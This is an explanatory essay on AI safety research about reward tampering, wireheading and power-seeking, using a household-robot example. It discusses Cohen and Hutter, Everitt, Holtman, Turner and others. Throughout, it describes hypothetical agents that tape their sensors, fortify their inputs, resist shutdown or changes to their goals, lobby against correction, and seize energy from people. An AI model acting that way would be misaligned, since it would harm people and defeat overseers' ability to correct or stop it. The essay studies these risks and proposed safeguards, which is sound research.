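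In an article for The Decoder, Cohen and Hutter also write that deploying a sufficiently advanced reinforcement-learning agent would likely be incompatible with humanity's survival. Their reason, as summarised in the University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans*, is that the agent would outcompete people for resources such as energy. The argument holds only if the agent can defeat anyone who tries to stop it and keeps using resources after it has secured its reward.

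### Objections and proposed ways out

One of the hosts of Hear This Idea asked Cohen why the makers don't just tell the agent to improve the world. Cohen answered that a reinforcement-learning program picks actions based on past actions, observations and rewards, and that nobody has a clear way to turn a sentence into a program that picks actions as the sentence asks. That is a fair description of the programs he had in mind, but it is a weaker reply for language models, which do act on written instructions, although following an instruction is different from having its content as a final goal.

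The other host suggested showing the agent several figures, such as national income and self-reported life satisfaction. Cohen replied that income figures would probably be worse than the magic box, since people care about more than income, and that these figures would also reach the agent through a physical system, as the box's number does. Adding measures may improve the goal, but it does not make the channel harder to control.

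Cohen and colleagues discuss five approaches to avoiding the problem, each of which removes something the argument depends on, and raise concerns about them. A *myopic* agent maximises only its next reward, so it has no reason to run an experiment that would only increase later rewards, but it also cannot carry out long projects for its makers. Myopia may also be hard to guarantee in a system whose workings nobody designed. When a host of the Hear This Idea interview brought up teaching a dog a single trick, Cohen replied that the dog probably plans further ahead than that and may come into the room because it expects a reward there.

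In *imitation learning*, an agent does what it predicts a person would do, so it will rarely tape a camera, but it will also rarely do much better than the people it copies. A *quantilizer* chooses at random from, say, the best tenth of the actions a person might take, so it is unlikely to choose a bizarre plan with an enormous predicted reward, which a maximiser would be certain to choose. *Risk aversion* makes an agent expect the worst from unfamiliar situations, such as holding a card in front of the camera. In *inverse reinforcement learning*, the agent infers people's goals from their behaviour. This leaves no reward signal to seize, but the agent may still be able to influence the behaviour it learns from, just as a value learner can talk an owner into saying "spicy".

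Some critics reject the picture of the agent as a planner that looks up its future reward. Many learning agents choose actions using a *learned estimate* of how good each one is, based on rewards they have already received. If the household machine has only received reward for cooking, it has learned to value cooking. Tape has never brought it reward, so it may not rate a plan involving tape highly, even if it can predict that the register would show a 10. Similarly, someone who has never tried cocaine can know that it would feel extremely good and still not want any.

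This makes such agents less likely to take control, but does not rule it out. One accident like the cat's is enough to start changing the estimates, and the machine may then try to repeat it. A machine that values high readings, and not only cooking, could also learn to turn the dial with its own gripper while ignoring the cable behind the wall. Whether an agent resists may depend on what it happened to try during training, and on whether its makers adjusted the learning process so that its estimates do not simply follow reward. Whether real training produces agents that plan for reward is a separate, empirical question.

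### Judging an act by the goal held before it

A person who turns down cocaine judges it by the values they have now. If they took it regularly, they might come to value little else, and by those later values starting would look like a good decision. Tomasik similarly argues that a smart agent may decline to wirehead because the result is bad by its *current* values, however pleased its altered successor would be.

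Hibbard applied this to himself. He predicts from his model of the world that methamphetamine addiction would change his motives, so that he no longer cared about his health or his wife. He cares about them now, so he counts the change as a bad consequence.

It makes no difference whether the register machine judges taping the dial by its present values or its later ones, because its goal is a high figure both before and after. Judging by present values protects an agent only if those values are about something other than the figure. Two designs intended to prevent wireheading use this idea, and they protect against different things.

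### Hibbard's model-based utility functions

In papers from 2011 and 2012, Hibbard proposed computing utility from the agent's model of the world instead of from its observations. The agent first infers a model of its environment from its whole history of actions and observations, then applies the utility function to the things in that model, both past and predicted.

A household machine built this way would reject the tape because its model predicts that the owner would be hungry. Programming the delusion box scores badly for the same reason, and it also deprives the agent of the observations it needs to keep its model accurate. Hibbard says his 2012 paper gives examples of agents that have such utility functions and do not choose to delude themselves.

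A world model is not enough by itself. Tomasik notes that an ordinary model-based learner also builds a model, but uses it to get more of some simple reward, such as eating a dot in Pac-Man. That agent would use its excellent model to find the tape. He contrasts such simple rewards with "belief-based" rewards, which depend on what the agent thinks is true. For example, an animal can feel relief when it comes to believe it is safe from predators, even if its raw sensory input has not changed.

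An agent whose rewards depend on its beliefs can earn them through false beliefs, as the LessWrong essay's agent did. A false belief that the lion had gone would satisfy an animal that wanted only the relief. An animal that wanted to be safe would have to judge a plan by where the lion will be, not by where it will *think* the lion is. Hibbard's agent avoids this problem only if it scores the predicted world itself rather than its own future beliefs about that world.

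The design also depends on an accurate model. Hibbard accepts this, but says that agents with inaccurate models will fail in much simpler ways than wireheading. His example is that if he mistook a pistol for a hair dryer, he might shoot himself while drying his hair. This comparison is a little too reassuring, because he wouldn't be looking for pistols that resemble hair dryers, whereas an agent that searches thousands of plans for the highest score tends to pick plans that its model overrates. For example, if the model has learned to recognise a satisfied owner mainly by a smile, the agent may find a plan that makes the owner smile without satisfying them.

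*Superintelligence and wireheading* tentatively suggests that even an agent with a goal about the world may wirehead if parts of its algorithm become much more capable than the agent as a whole. The household machine might contain a component that estimates the owner's mood and is scored on how well its estimates match later ones. If that component became a skilled planner, it could improve its score by making the later estimates easier to match. The machine's overall goal would still be about the owner, but part of the machine would be pursuing a goal about its own inputs. This could happen only in designs that allow parts of a system to acquire goals of their own.

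### Everitt and colleagues on tampering with the reward function

Hibbard's design replaces the reward signal, while Everitt, Hutter and their co-authors kept reward and changed how the agent uses it. Their peer-reviewed paper, *Reward tampering problems and solutions in reinforcement learning*, studies when a reinforcement-learning agent has an instrumental goal to tamper with its reward process. *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*, a shorter account by Everitt, Kumar and Hutter, distinguishes "reward gaming", which exploits a badly specified reward function, from "reward tampering", which changes the function. For example, some versions of Super Mario contain a bug that lets a player run arbitrary code by making the right sequence of moves, and an agent could in principle use it to redefine the score.

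They illustrate tampering with a small grid world containing rocks, diamonds and movable words. The words determine what earns reward, which at first is bringing diamonds to a goal area. The agent can push the words, as in the puzzle game *Baba Is You*, so that rocks earn reward instead. There are more rocks than diamonds, so an agent that maximises total reward pushes the word first and then collects rocks, even though the user wanted diamonds.

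Everitt and colleagues give the agent access to the reward function, so that it can check how any situation would score, and have it judge every plan by the current function. They call this current-RF optimisation, where RF stands for reward function. Suppose a grid contains three diamonds and eight rocks, and the agent is rewarded for diamonds but can push a word that changes the reward description to reward rocks. Collecting the diamonds scores 3 under the current description. Pushing the word and collecting the rocks would score 8 under the new description, but it scores 0 under the current one because it delivers no diamonds. A standard agent prefers the plan that scores 8, whereas the current-RF agent compares 3 with 0 and collects the diamonds.

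They explain the difference by tracing how an action can affect later reward. A standard agent can raise its reward by moving diamonds or by altering the reward function, so it has an incentive to do both. In a current-RF agent, the function that scores the plan is already fixed when the agent acts. A different function might suit the agent better, but no action it takes can change the one that scores its plan.

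In the experiments, the standard agent quickly learned to tamper and the current-RF agent did not. The standard agent collected more reward, but the current-RF agent did much better at collecting diamonds. The tested version of the current-RF agent kept two learned estimates, one for rocks and one for diamonds, and followed whichever matched the current description. If it pushed the word by accident, it could switch to collecting rocks. The design therefore removes the motive for changing the reward function, but does not undo a change once it has happened.

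Everitt and colleagues prefer this to encrypting or isolating the reward function, because they expect a sufficiently capable agent to find ways around most defences. They think developers could fairly easily adapt most algorithms that plan with a model. Algorithms that learn directly which actions earn reward, without predicting the consequences, may be harder to adapt.

This design can make it harder for a user to change the agent's task later. If the agent foresees that it will follow a new reward function after the change, but judges that future by its current function, it has a reason to stop the user from making the change. The chess robot resists learning to value checkers for the same reason, which is why Omohundro expected almost all systems to protect their utility functions. Everitt and colleagues say their longer paper also examines the agent's willingness to accept correction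 and its incentive for self-preservation.

### The tampering that remains

If the household machine became a current-RF agent, it would have no reason to rewrite the code that converts a picture of the dial into a number. But the unchanged code gives a 10 to a picture of a taped dial, so the machine would tape the dial instead. Heinisch likewise treats tampering with perception data as a different problem from rewriting the memory that holds the utility function.

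| What the machine tampers with | In the kitchen | What removes the reason for it |
|---|---|---|
| The reward function | Rewrite the code so that every picture counts as a 10 | Judging plans by the present function |
| The inputs | Tape the dial or hold a photograph in front of the lens | A goal about the owner, applied to an accurate model of the world |
| Its own beliefs | Alter the software that infers the owner's mood | Scoring the predicted world, not the predicted belief |
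| Feedback about the goal | Talk the owner into giving higher ratings | Neither design alone; it depends on how the machine learns from feedback |

Everitt and colleagues treat the last three as further tampering problems and argue that the design principles for handling them are compatible, so one agent could use them all. They also say that researchers still need to turn the principles into practical algorithms and check that these work where several kinds of tampering are possible.

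Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who surveyed the literature in 2013, was less hopeful. He concluded that wireheading remained an unsolved problem for rational self-improving machines above a certain level of capability, although many people believed such machines would choose not to do it. Both sides have a point. An agent that cares about the owner, and uses a good model to judge its plans by that goal, has no reason to tape the dial, but its makers would first have to give it that goal.

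## Once its inputs are secured, would it stop or keep spending on protection?

Suppose the household machine with the register goal has taped its dial at 10, and the owner hasn't noticed. The figure in the register cannot go higher, and the machine still has 1,000 units of surplus energy. People who write about such machines tend to predict either that the machine will fall idle, like an addict with an endless supply, or that it will spend everything it can get on making sure nobody removes the tape.

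### The addict and the fortress

The picture of the idle addict comes from human drug use and from the rats that pressed a bar to stimulate their own brains. Ring and Orseau point out that the comparison fails for their reinforcement-learning agent, because it doesn't lose any of its ability to reason or perceive its surroundings, as a person on drugs does. Their goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents are more like addicts, because using the delusion box blinds them to threats such as the owner approaching with scissors.

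Cohen also expects a kind of addiction, but one that leaves the agent able to plan. In the University of Oxford's summary of his work, an agent glues a photograph of a smiling person to its camera and then continues to choose effective actions to keep it there, which might include eliminating anyone who could take it down.

In an October 2022 article for The Conversation, Cohen and Hutter explain why the agent would never finish protecting its camera. The agent is trying to raise the probability that the camera sees a 1 for ever. Asteroids, cosmic rays and meddling humans could all damage the camera, and more energy can always reduce the risk a little further. The agent would compete with people for every joule of usable energy on Earth and use it all to fortify the camera.

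People are an especially likely target if they are part of the input channel. In an interview with Hear This Idea, Cohen suggests that the ultimate example of reinforcement learning is a person at a computer reporting how happy they are with the world, while an AI tries to make the world better by that person's standards. Once such an AI controls the keyboard, it no longer needs the person for its reward, and the person might try to take the keyboard back.

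### What one more unit of protection is worth

An example with invented numbers shows how the fortress argument works. Suppose the machine's utility is 1 if it keeps control of its input and 0 if it loses control. After it has spent *R* units of energy on protection, its chance of losing control is

p(*R*) = 0.01 × 2^(−*R*)

Without protection the risk is 1%, and each unit of energy spent on protection halves the remaining risk. The first unit adds 0.005 to expected utility, the tenth about 0.00001, and the hundredth about 8 × 10⁻³³. The gains keep shrinking but are always positive. If the machine cares about nothing else, it has no better use for the energy, so it spends even the thousandth unit on protection.

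Now suppose the machine also cares slightly about counting sand, and each unit of energy spent on counting adds 0.00001 to its utility. The ninth unit of protection adds about 0.00002, which is more than counting would add, but the tenth adds slightly less than 0.00001. The machine therefore spends nine units on protection and the other 991, or 99% of its surplus, on counting sand, even though those 991 units together add less than 0.01 to its utility and control of the register is worth 1.

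This result depends on how quickly the returns to protection fall. If the chance of loss is 0.01/(1 + *R*) instead, the tenth unit removes only about 9% of the remaining risk, which always leaves more for later units to remove. The result also depends on the stakes, because a machine could lose many evenings' readings at once. The table shows how many of its 1,000 units the machine would spend on protection when counting sand is worth 0.00001 per unit.

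| What the machine would lose | Chance of loss 0.01 × 2^(−*R*) | Chance of loss 0.01/(1 + *R*) |
|---|---|---|
| One evening's reading, worth 1 | 9 | 31 |
| 1,000 evenings' readings, worth 1,000 | 19 | 999 |

When the stakes are high and each addition to protection reduces the risk only slightly, a machine that likes counting sand would keep spending on protection, almost exactly as Cohen and Hutter predict. Nobody has data that would settle how quickly risk falls with spending, and the answer probably varies with the threat. A lock on the kitchen door would stop most interference by people and use few resources, but tracking every comet that might hit the kitchen would use a lot and barely reduce the risk.

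Protection can also create risks. A wall around the kitchen would make the owner suspicious, and every guard robot is one more thing that can malfunction. Suppose each unit halves the original risk but adds 0.00001 to the chance of loss in some other way. The machine then stops after nine units even if it cares about nothing else, because the tenth would do slightly more harm than good. But a capable agent would look for forms of protection without this drawback, such as keeping energy in reserve for emergencies. A machine with a large reserve would look idle while keeping that energy from everyone else.

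Limited numerical precision could also make the machine stop spending on protection. Standard 64-bit arithmetic rounds a number close enough to 1 to exactly 1. In the halving example, the machine's calculated chance of keeping control would reach exactly 1 after 48 units, and further protection would appear to gain nothing. This limit depends on which number the machine stores. If it stored the chance of *loss* instead, it could still detect gains past the thousandth unit.

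A machine with nothing left to gain might still keep acting. When several actions have the same expected utility, maximising utility does not determine which one it takes. Ring and Orseau's agents take whichever action comes first in a fixed order, which could be doing nothing or turning on the oven. If the designers want the machine to stop once it has nothing left to gain, they have to build in a preference for inaction.

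### Would it fight for more?

So far we have assumed that the machine already owns the energy. Seizing energy from people would be a gamble, because if it failed, the machine could lose the input it already controls. Suppose it is 99% sure of keeping control. Even all the energy on Earth could raise that to 100% at most. If the attempt has a chance *q* of failing, and failure means losing everything, then trying gives the machine at most a 1 − *q* chance of keeping control, which is worse than 99% if *q* is above 1%. Once the machine has bought nine units of protection, the remaining risk is about 0.002%, and it should refuse any attempt with a higher chance of failure.

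This is a good reason to doubt that an agent with well-protected inputs would start a war to protect them slightly better. But it doesn't give the agent a reason to avoid quieter ways of growing, such as buying electricity or putting up solar panels in a desert, which may involve almost no risk to its inputs.

The calculation also changes if the machine thinks there is a substantial chance it will lose control. If it thinks there is a 40% chance that the owner will dismantle it next week, it should accept any attempt to seize complete control that has less than a 40% chance of failure. The owner would therefore strengthen its reason to seize control by preparing to switch it off, and weaken that reason by credibly agreeing to leave the tape alone.

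Cohen and Hutter assume that a sufficiently advanced agent would beat people in a head-to-head contest. In the example, this means that *q* is very small, so even one percentage point could be worth fighting for. Their conclusion is more plausible for an agent far stronger than everyone else than for one roughly matched with the people around it.

### Protecting the input and protecting the machine

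The fortress protects a camera, whereas Omohundro's argument is about an agent protecting itself. An agent that does one will usually do the other, but not always. Suppose the machine's goal is for a certain register in the basement to read 10, whether or not anybody is there to read it. The machine could let its owner scrap it after fitting a circuit that holds the register at 10 and sealing the basement, provided the seal would last without a guard. If the goal is instead to *receive* as much reward as possible, the machine can't let its owner scrap it, because it would receive no reward afterwards.

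Ring and Orseau examined agents that have to receive their reward and can also die. The agents were at first immortal, but Ring and Orseau then put each agent's code inside its environment, which could read and overwrite it. For the reinforcement-learning agent, they considered a special case with only two possible programs, the original agent and a "simpleton" that always takes the same action and makes the delusion box show a reward of 0. The original agent also receives accurate information about its surroundings, so using the box does not blind it.

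The original agent programs the box to show a reward of 1 and receives 1 at every step while its code remains intact. If something replaces it with the simpleton, the reward drops to 0. Ring and Orseau compare this agent with a "survival agent", whose utility is 1 at each step if its code is unchanged and 0 otherwise. The two agents have the same utility at every step and look equally far ahead, so they choose the same actions, regardless of what the reward originally measured.

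The argument applies to an agent that already knows its environment. Ring and Orseau think it is reasonable to expect the same behaviour eventually from an agent that has to learn its environment. They also believe their special case illustrates a more general point about reward-maximising agents in the real world.

But an agent that wants only to survive might spend little on protection, because sometimes the safest course is to do very little. Ring and Orseau describe an environment that deletes the agent's code for one step whenever it takes a particular action, then restores it. Once the agent thinks it likely enough that its environment works this way, it never takes that action again. The danger may have passed long ago, but the agent can't find out without risking another deletion. A household machine that once lost power when it opened the cellar door might never open it again, even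 if there were a spare generator behind it. So the survival result shows what the agent would use its resources for, but how much it would spend depends on the threats it believes it faces and what it can do about them.

Ring and Orseau's other agents face different trade-offs. The goal-seeking agent might first make itself safe by hiding, eliminating threats or negotiating, and only then use the box. The prediction-seeking agent has to look at its surroundings to avoid danger, but it loses a point for every surprise, so it may prefer the box even if that shortens its life. The knowledge-seeking agent has to survive to learn, but it makes no progress if it sees nothing new. So, like the machine that enjoys counting sand, it has a use for surplus resources beyond protection.

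### How the goal counts readings

The register goal adds up the readings from every evening. Counting them differently can greatly change how much the machine has to protect.

If the goal is to receive the highest possible reading, a 10, just *once*, the machine needs to keep control only until that reading arrives. Ring and Orseau's goal-seeking agent has a goal of this kind. Delay lowers its utility, so it has a reason to hurry but no reason to protect its input afterwards. Bostrom's paperclip agent kept using resources after making its 32 paperclips because it could always check them again. A machine whose goal is about its own input has less to check, although it might still be unsure whether its memory of receiving the 10 is accurate.

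With a running total, every future evening adds something, and the machine could lose all of it by losing control tonight. This makes long-term protection much more valuable. Discounting can limit that value by making each evening count for slightly less than the one before. With a discount factor of 0.99, a reading on evening *t* counts for 0.99^*t* as much as one tonight, so a reading on evening 1,000 counts for only about 0.00004 as much.

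Suppose each evening's reading is worth 1 and a comet will certainly hit the kitchen on evening 1,000. For the machine that discounts, its whole endless future is worth 1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … = 100, and everything from evening 1,000 onwards is worth about 0.004, so it would give up less than a hundredth of tonight's reading to stop the comet. A machine that weights each of 10,000 evenings equally would be willing to give up all 1,000 evenings before the impact to save the 9,000 after it.

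Discounting has much less effect on near-term threats. If the owner might come home tonight with the scissors, the machine stands to lose the full 100. Discounting makes distant gains very small but never zero, so a machine with no other use for its energy would still guard against the comet. Discounting makes the machine more likely to spend its surplus on other goals only if it already has some.

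Ring and Orseau's reinforcement-learning agent uses a sharper cut-off. It gives full weight to rewards up to a fixed number of steps ahead and none to later ones. If that number is 100, the machine has no reason to consider the comet tonight. But its horizon moves forward as time passes, so the impact falls within it on evening 900. The machine then has a strong reason to prevent the impact, but may have too little time to do so.

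An episode, by contrast, has a fixed end. Suppose the machine values only the readings it receives before midnight tonight. At 6 p.m. it has a reason to guard the tape for the next six hours, but not after midnight. A wall that takes a week to build would not help it. This fits Cohen and Hutter's suggestion that policymakers consider banning agents that plan over the long term with extensive computation in environments that include humans.

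Short episodes help only if the agent cannot extend them. If an episode ends when the owner presses a button, the agent has a reason to keep the owner away from the button. A short episode also does not prevent lasting damage, because an agent that puts no value on what happens afterward has no reason to clean up, or to make any guard robots it built stop when the episode ends. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (Holtman, 2020) found a similar indifference in a simulated agent that planned as though nobody would ever press its stop button. The agent had no preference between building a helper that could obey a stop signal and building one that took the same resources but could not.

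Cohen and Hutter, with Badri Vellambi, have also tried to design a general agent with no lasting ambitions. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* describes their attempt, an algorithm called BoMAI. It would take far too much computation to run, but they hope its design features could be carried over to practical systems.

In all these examples, a single reading has a highest possible value. If the register can grow without limit, the machine can also use its surplus to add memory. A register with *n* binary digits can store numbers up to 2^*n* − 1, so each extra digit roughly doubles the highest possible reading. The machine would therefore keep adding memory indefinitely.

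A machine whose reading has no maximum would also take much bigger gambles. When the reading has a maximum, a machine that is 99% secure has almost nothing to gain by seizing resources. If success would double the reading, the same machine should try at roughly even odds, even if failure means losing everything. Holtman gives the example of an agent that maximises expected car production, which would accept a bet with a 25.0001% chance of quadrupling production and otherwise reducing it to nothing. He notes that most people would find this unacceptable because they also value predictable production.

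### Guarding a car factory's computer

Holtman (2020), in *AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function*, considers how makers could limit an agent's incentive to seize its input without making it spend all its resources on protection. In his example, an agent runs a car factory, and a sensor counts the petrol cars built there. The agent's "core", the computer that runs it, is in a separate building. A sufficiently intelligent agent would have a reason to dig up the sensor's cable and feed false counts through it. Encrypting the data would prevent this, but the agent could still inject false counts at the sensor or inside the core.

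Holtman's remedy is to cap the reward from the sensor at a constant *C*, which he sets at twice the production rate he expects over the next few months:

reward = min(*C*, cars counted)

The agent cannot earn more than *C* from a false count, however large the count is. Holtman also surrounds the core with 5 metres of mostly empty space and monitors that space with sensors. If any new object enters the space, the agent receives a penalty large enough to cancel the most it could ever earn from false counts.

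In an example with invented numbers, the factory honestly produces 10 cars per step, so the cap *C* is 20. With a discount factor of 0.9, honest production is worth 10 + 9 + 8.1 + … = 100, while false counts at the cap are worth 200. An attack on the core brings a single penalty of 200 if the sensors detect it. If the agent expects detection with probability *d*, an attack is worth 200 − 200*d*, which is zero when detection is certain. Honest work is better whenever *d* is more than a half.

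Setting the penalty at a billion could lead the agent to give up making cars and guard the building instead, because the penalty applies to anything that enters the space, even if the agent did not send it. Suppose there is a one-in-a-million chance that a trespasser or a falling tree will get in, and the agent could prevent this by guarding the building instead of making cars. With a penalty of 200, prevention is worth 0.0002, so the agent keeps making cars, but with a penalty of a billion, prevention is worth 1,000, or ten times as much as all the cars.

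Holtman warns that an arbitrarily huge penalty would make a sufficiently capable agent divert all its resources from making cars to protecting its computer core against natural disasters and possible human attackers. This would be economically useless and could endanger people who had no intention of attacking. He infers this from the agent's incentives and does not simulate it. His example shows that an agent can put everything into protection even if it cares about more than its inputs. This agent values making cars, but its makers have given it a stronger reason to guard the core.

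Very large penalties also make an agent easy to exploit. In *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, Holtman simulates an agent in a small artificial world where a creature called the Bribal Cat offers it petrol cars, worth 2 points each, if the agent lets its reward function change. The agent refuses 4 cars but accepts 6. When Holtman adds a penalty of 10,000 points for any change to the reward function, the agent refuses 5,004 cars but accepts 5,006.

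The penalty makes the agent much harder to bribe, but an attacker could instead threaten to alter its reward function unless it hands over two cars. Those cars are worth 4 points, so the agent would hand them over if it thought there was more than a 4 in 10,000 chance that the attacker would carry out the threat. Holtman also expects an excessive penalty to lead to elaborate defences against unlikely hazards such as giant meteorites.

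An agent has a reason to spend resources on protection only if it believes that a danger exists and that its actions could reduce it. One of Holtman's simpler agents knows its world perfectly but spends nothing on protecting its reward function, because nothing in that world can alter it. Spending would also be pointless against his Unstoppable Weasel, which chews through an agent's wiring whatever the agent does. A learning system might also fail to realise that anyone could physically tamper with its core, and would then have no reason to attack or guard it.

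A learning agent's mistakes can also make a well-chosen penalty useless. Holtman imagines an agent that paints pink polka dots on one of its robots and drives it into the core building. The agent has never seen how the sensors respond to such a robot, and it wrongly predicts only a 0.027% chance per step that they will trigger the penalty. A penalty of 200 would do little to deter an agent with that belief. Holtman therefore expects the makers to monitor the agent and adjust its reward function over time through a dedicated input terminal.

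An agent that protects its reward function would ordinarily resist these adjustments. Holtman's design adds a balancing term that compensates the agent for any expected reward it loses when people change its goal, so it has nothing to gain by stopping them. He tested this in a simulated factory where people eventually decide they want electric cars instead of petrol cars. The agent never lobbied for a delay when it had the balancing term, but without it, the agent used some of its resources to lobby whenever it had any power to do so. In a more complicated version, where people could also disable the petrol-car machinery if the agent seemed to ignore them, the agent with the balancing term lobbied when it had moderate influence, but not when it had very little or a great deal.

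## How does this differ from claims about randomly chosen goals?

The taped dial and the fortified camera both follow from a goal about the machine's own inputs. A better-known argument about advanced AI assumes no particular kind of goal. It treats the AI's goal as if it had been drawn at random, and concludes that the AI would probably gather resources and leave nothing of value behind. People often confuse these two arguments with each other and with Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, so a good objection to one can seem to refute all three.

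### Three separate claims

The orthogonality thesis is the claim that agents can exist with almost any combination of intelligence and goals. Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis*, an entry on a reference site about AI alignment, describes a hypothetical alien who pays people a million dollars for every paperclip they make. People would have no special trouble working out how to make many paperclips, so a mind that valued paperclips for their own sake should be able to do it too. To refute the thesis, someone would have to show that intelligent agents cannot hold some large class of goals, for example because every good planner ends up caring about the suffering of others.

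Small exceptions do little to weaken the orthogonality thesis. The discussion in *Beliefs are chosen to serve goals* points out that some goals don't fit into a simple model of the world, so a thermostat presumably cannot value world peace. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020) distinguishes a weak form of the thesis, in which each pairing of intelligence and goal is possible in *some* environment, from a strong form, in which it is possible in *every* environment. The paper claims counterexamples only to the strong form. In an invented example, if a powerful neighbour destroyed every machine that valued sand, an intelligent machine with that goal might have to change it to survive, but could keep it anywhere else.

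The random-goal claim is that most goals, under some way of counting or weighting them, favour gaining resources and lead to futures that people would find worthless. It would be false if most goals needed few resources, or if the resulting futures contained much that people value.

The specification claim is that the goals people can easily write down tend to concern the AI's own inputs. Someone could refute it by finding an easy and reliable way to write goals about the world for machines that learn their own models. A survey of random goals would not refute it, because the goals that are easy to write are not a random sample of all goals.

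Each of these claims could be true without the others. If any mind could have any goal, but nearly all goals resembled wanting a single cup of tea, orthogonality would be true and the random-goal claim false. If intelligence were compatible with only ten goals, all pointless and requiring endless resources, the random-goal claim would be true and orthogonality false. The specification claim could hold in either case.

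*A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* argues that some writers defend a claim about which goals are possible and then rely on a claim about which are likely. In a draft paper, *Instrumental Convergence?*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow describes Bostrom as reasoning that orthogonality suggests a superintelligent AI is unlikely to have desires like ours, and that instrumental convergence suggests it will be dangerous whatever its desires are. But the possibility that an AI could have other desires doesn't show that it is unlikely to have desires like ours. Yudkowsky and Soares support the claim about likelihood by appealing to how AIs are built now. In *Instrumental Convergence*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, they write that present methods can produce AIs with an enormous variety of final goals, which researchers struggle to predict or shape.

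### One end state against three

Suppose the household machine must choose between two doors. The left door leads to a scrapyard, where the machine will stay switched off permanently. The right door leads to a corridor, from which it can settle permanently in the kitchen, the cellar or the garden. Nobody knows the machine's goals, so someone assigns each of the four end states a utility drawn independently from the same continuous distribution.

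Two draws will almost never tie, and each of the four end states is equally likely to get the highest number. The scrapyard is therefore the best end state with probability 1/4. Otherwise the best one is behind the door on the right, so the machine goes right with probability 3/4, although nobody gave it the goal of surviving.

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) turned this kind of reasoning into theorems in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They start with any assignment of rewards and consider every rearrangement of it, so they don't have to assume one distribution. Of the 24 ways to arrange rewards of 4, 3, 2 and 1 among the four end states, six put the 4 on the scrapyard and 18 put it behind the door on the right. They say an action "tends" to be optimal if at least as many arrangements favour it as favour the alternative, whatever the original rewards were.

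The theorem guarantees only that the share is at least half. In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), Turner and Tadepalli raised this minimum to three-quarters for avoiding shutdown in a small example from the earlier paper. They also showed that more symmetry in the environment strengthens the tendency. They suggest that in the video game Pac-Man, perhaps only one reward function in a million makes it best to die immediately.

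Turner and colleagues define the power of a state as how well an agent could do from there, averaged over a distribution of goals. If rewards are drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, the scrapyard has power 1/2, the average of a single draw, and the corridor has power 3/4, the average of the highest of three draws. Under a distribution that always rewards being in the scrapyard, the scrapyard would have the most power.

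Their results apply to agents that act optimally in finite Markov decision processes, where the next state depends only on the present state and action. The shutdown result also assumes that the agent maximises its average reward over the long run. If the household machine cared only about its next step, it would compare the scrapyard with the corridor, and each would be equally likely to have the higher reward. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) makes the similar point that an agent that only has to fetch a coffee needs to survive just long enough to do it, whereas an agent with a broad goal has reasons to seek survival and resources on a much larger scale.

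Seeking power in this sense can be harmless. For example, most reward functions favour leaving a vase intact, because breaking it removes options. But Turner and colleagues warn that agents maximising average reward would generally stop people from deactivating them if they could. They only conjecture that such agents would gather resources at others' expense, and they say they do not yet understand formally when seeking power means disempowering others. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), extends the theory from optimal policies to learned ones.

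### Taking resources from a place the agent doesn't value

Benson-Tilsen and Soares reached a related conclusion without drawing goals at random. They divide the universe into regions, and the agent's utility is the sum of the values it places on the final state of each region. An agent is *indifferent* to a region if it values every state of that region equally. A *cheap lunch* is a plan within a region that may need resources at first but later replaces them, such as building solar panels.

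Suppose the agent is indifferent to a region that offers a "cheap lunch", and the resources gained there would let it do better elsewhere than it otherwise could. Benson-Tilsen and Soares prove that every optimal plan then takes resources from that region. The result still holds if the agent cares about the region a little, as long as the gains elsewhere are larger than anything it could lose there.

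Their toy example is a universe of bits. The agent can burn a 0 or a 1, which gives it one unit of energy and leaves a permanent X, or it can spend one unit to flip a bit. It wants as many 1s as possible. Suppose people live in a region that reads 1101, which the agent does not value, and a region it does value reads 0000. The agent burns all four of the people's bits, leaving XXXX, and uses the energy to flip its own region to 1111. If it placed some value on the people's region, it would burn or rearrange the bits there to suit itself, which might not suit the people.

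In the model, regions affect one another only through the agent's resources, and the agent knows what its actions will do. The agent is also outside the universe, which makes self-preservation awkward to represent. But the theorem holds for any goal that fits the model. Random choice of goals matters only for the inference that a typical AI would be indifferent to the region where people live.

It also applies to the register machine, which is indifferent to nearly everything, but only as long as more resources would help raise or protect its reading.

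Benson-Tilsen and Soares argue that plentiful resources in space would not give an AI a reason to leave the Earth alone, because it could collect resources from both. A square metre of land receives around 10 million joules of sunlight a day, so leaving it alone makes sense only if collecting that energy uses more resources than it provides. The agent would trade with people as long as trade brought in more resources than force would.

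### How strong is the pull towards power?

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow assumes for the sake of argument that an agent's desires are random and asks what standard decision theory then implies. He finds three biases: towards choices that leave less to chance, towards keeping one's present desires, and towards choices that allow more choices later.

The bias against chance shows up if the fork has three doors. Two each lead to a single end state, and the third leads to a coin toss between two others. If someone draws all four utilities uniformly between 0 and 1, the coin toss is the best choice with probability 7/24, or about 29%. This is a little less than a third because the average of two draws is less likely than a single draw to be very high.

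These biases can conflict. Gaining power usually keeps more plans open, which favours it, but it may also leave more to chance, which counts against it. Gallow, discussing *Instrumental Convergence?*, said he had no idea which bias would be stronger in a particular decision.

Gallow also warns that some definitions make it trivial that power is valuable. If "power" means the ability to pursue one's ends without giving anything up, everyone would necessarily want it. Nathaniel Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, similarly argues that Bostrom's case needs an account of what it is to "promote" a goal. A lock that raises the chance of dinner from 90% to 90.001% promotes dinner in one sense, but the household machine might still have better options than fitting it.

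A cost can quickly weaken the result at the fork. Suppose the owner blocks the door on the right, and getting past them costs the machine *c* in utility. With uniform draws and *c* between 0 and 1, it still goes right with probability

3/4 − *c* + *c*⁴/4

For most random goals, avoiding the scrapyard is better if it requires no sacrifice, but not if it means a fight with heavy losses. The share of goals for which avoiding it is better is 65% when the sacrifice, *c*, is 0.1, about 50% when *c* is 0.25, and 27% when *c* is 0.5.

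Christian Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, defends a limited version of the convergence claim. He measures an agent's power by the set of lotteries it can bring about, where a lottery is a probability distribution over final outcomes. If one option makes available every lottery that another does, plus others, a random agent is more likely to choose it. If the option extends the set in every direction, a random agent will almost certainly choose it, and will accept at least a small risk to do so. This prediction about risk partly answers the charge that the convergence claim is trivial.

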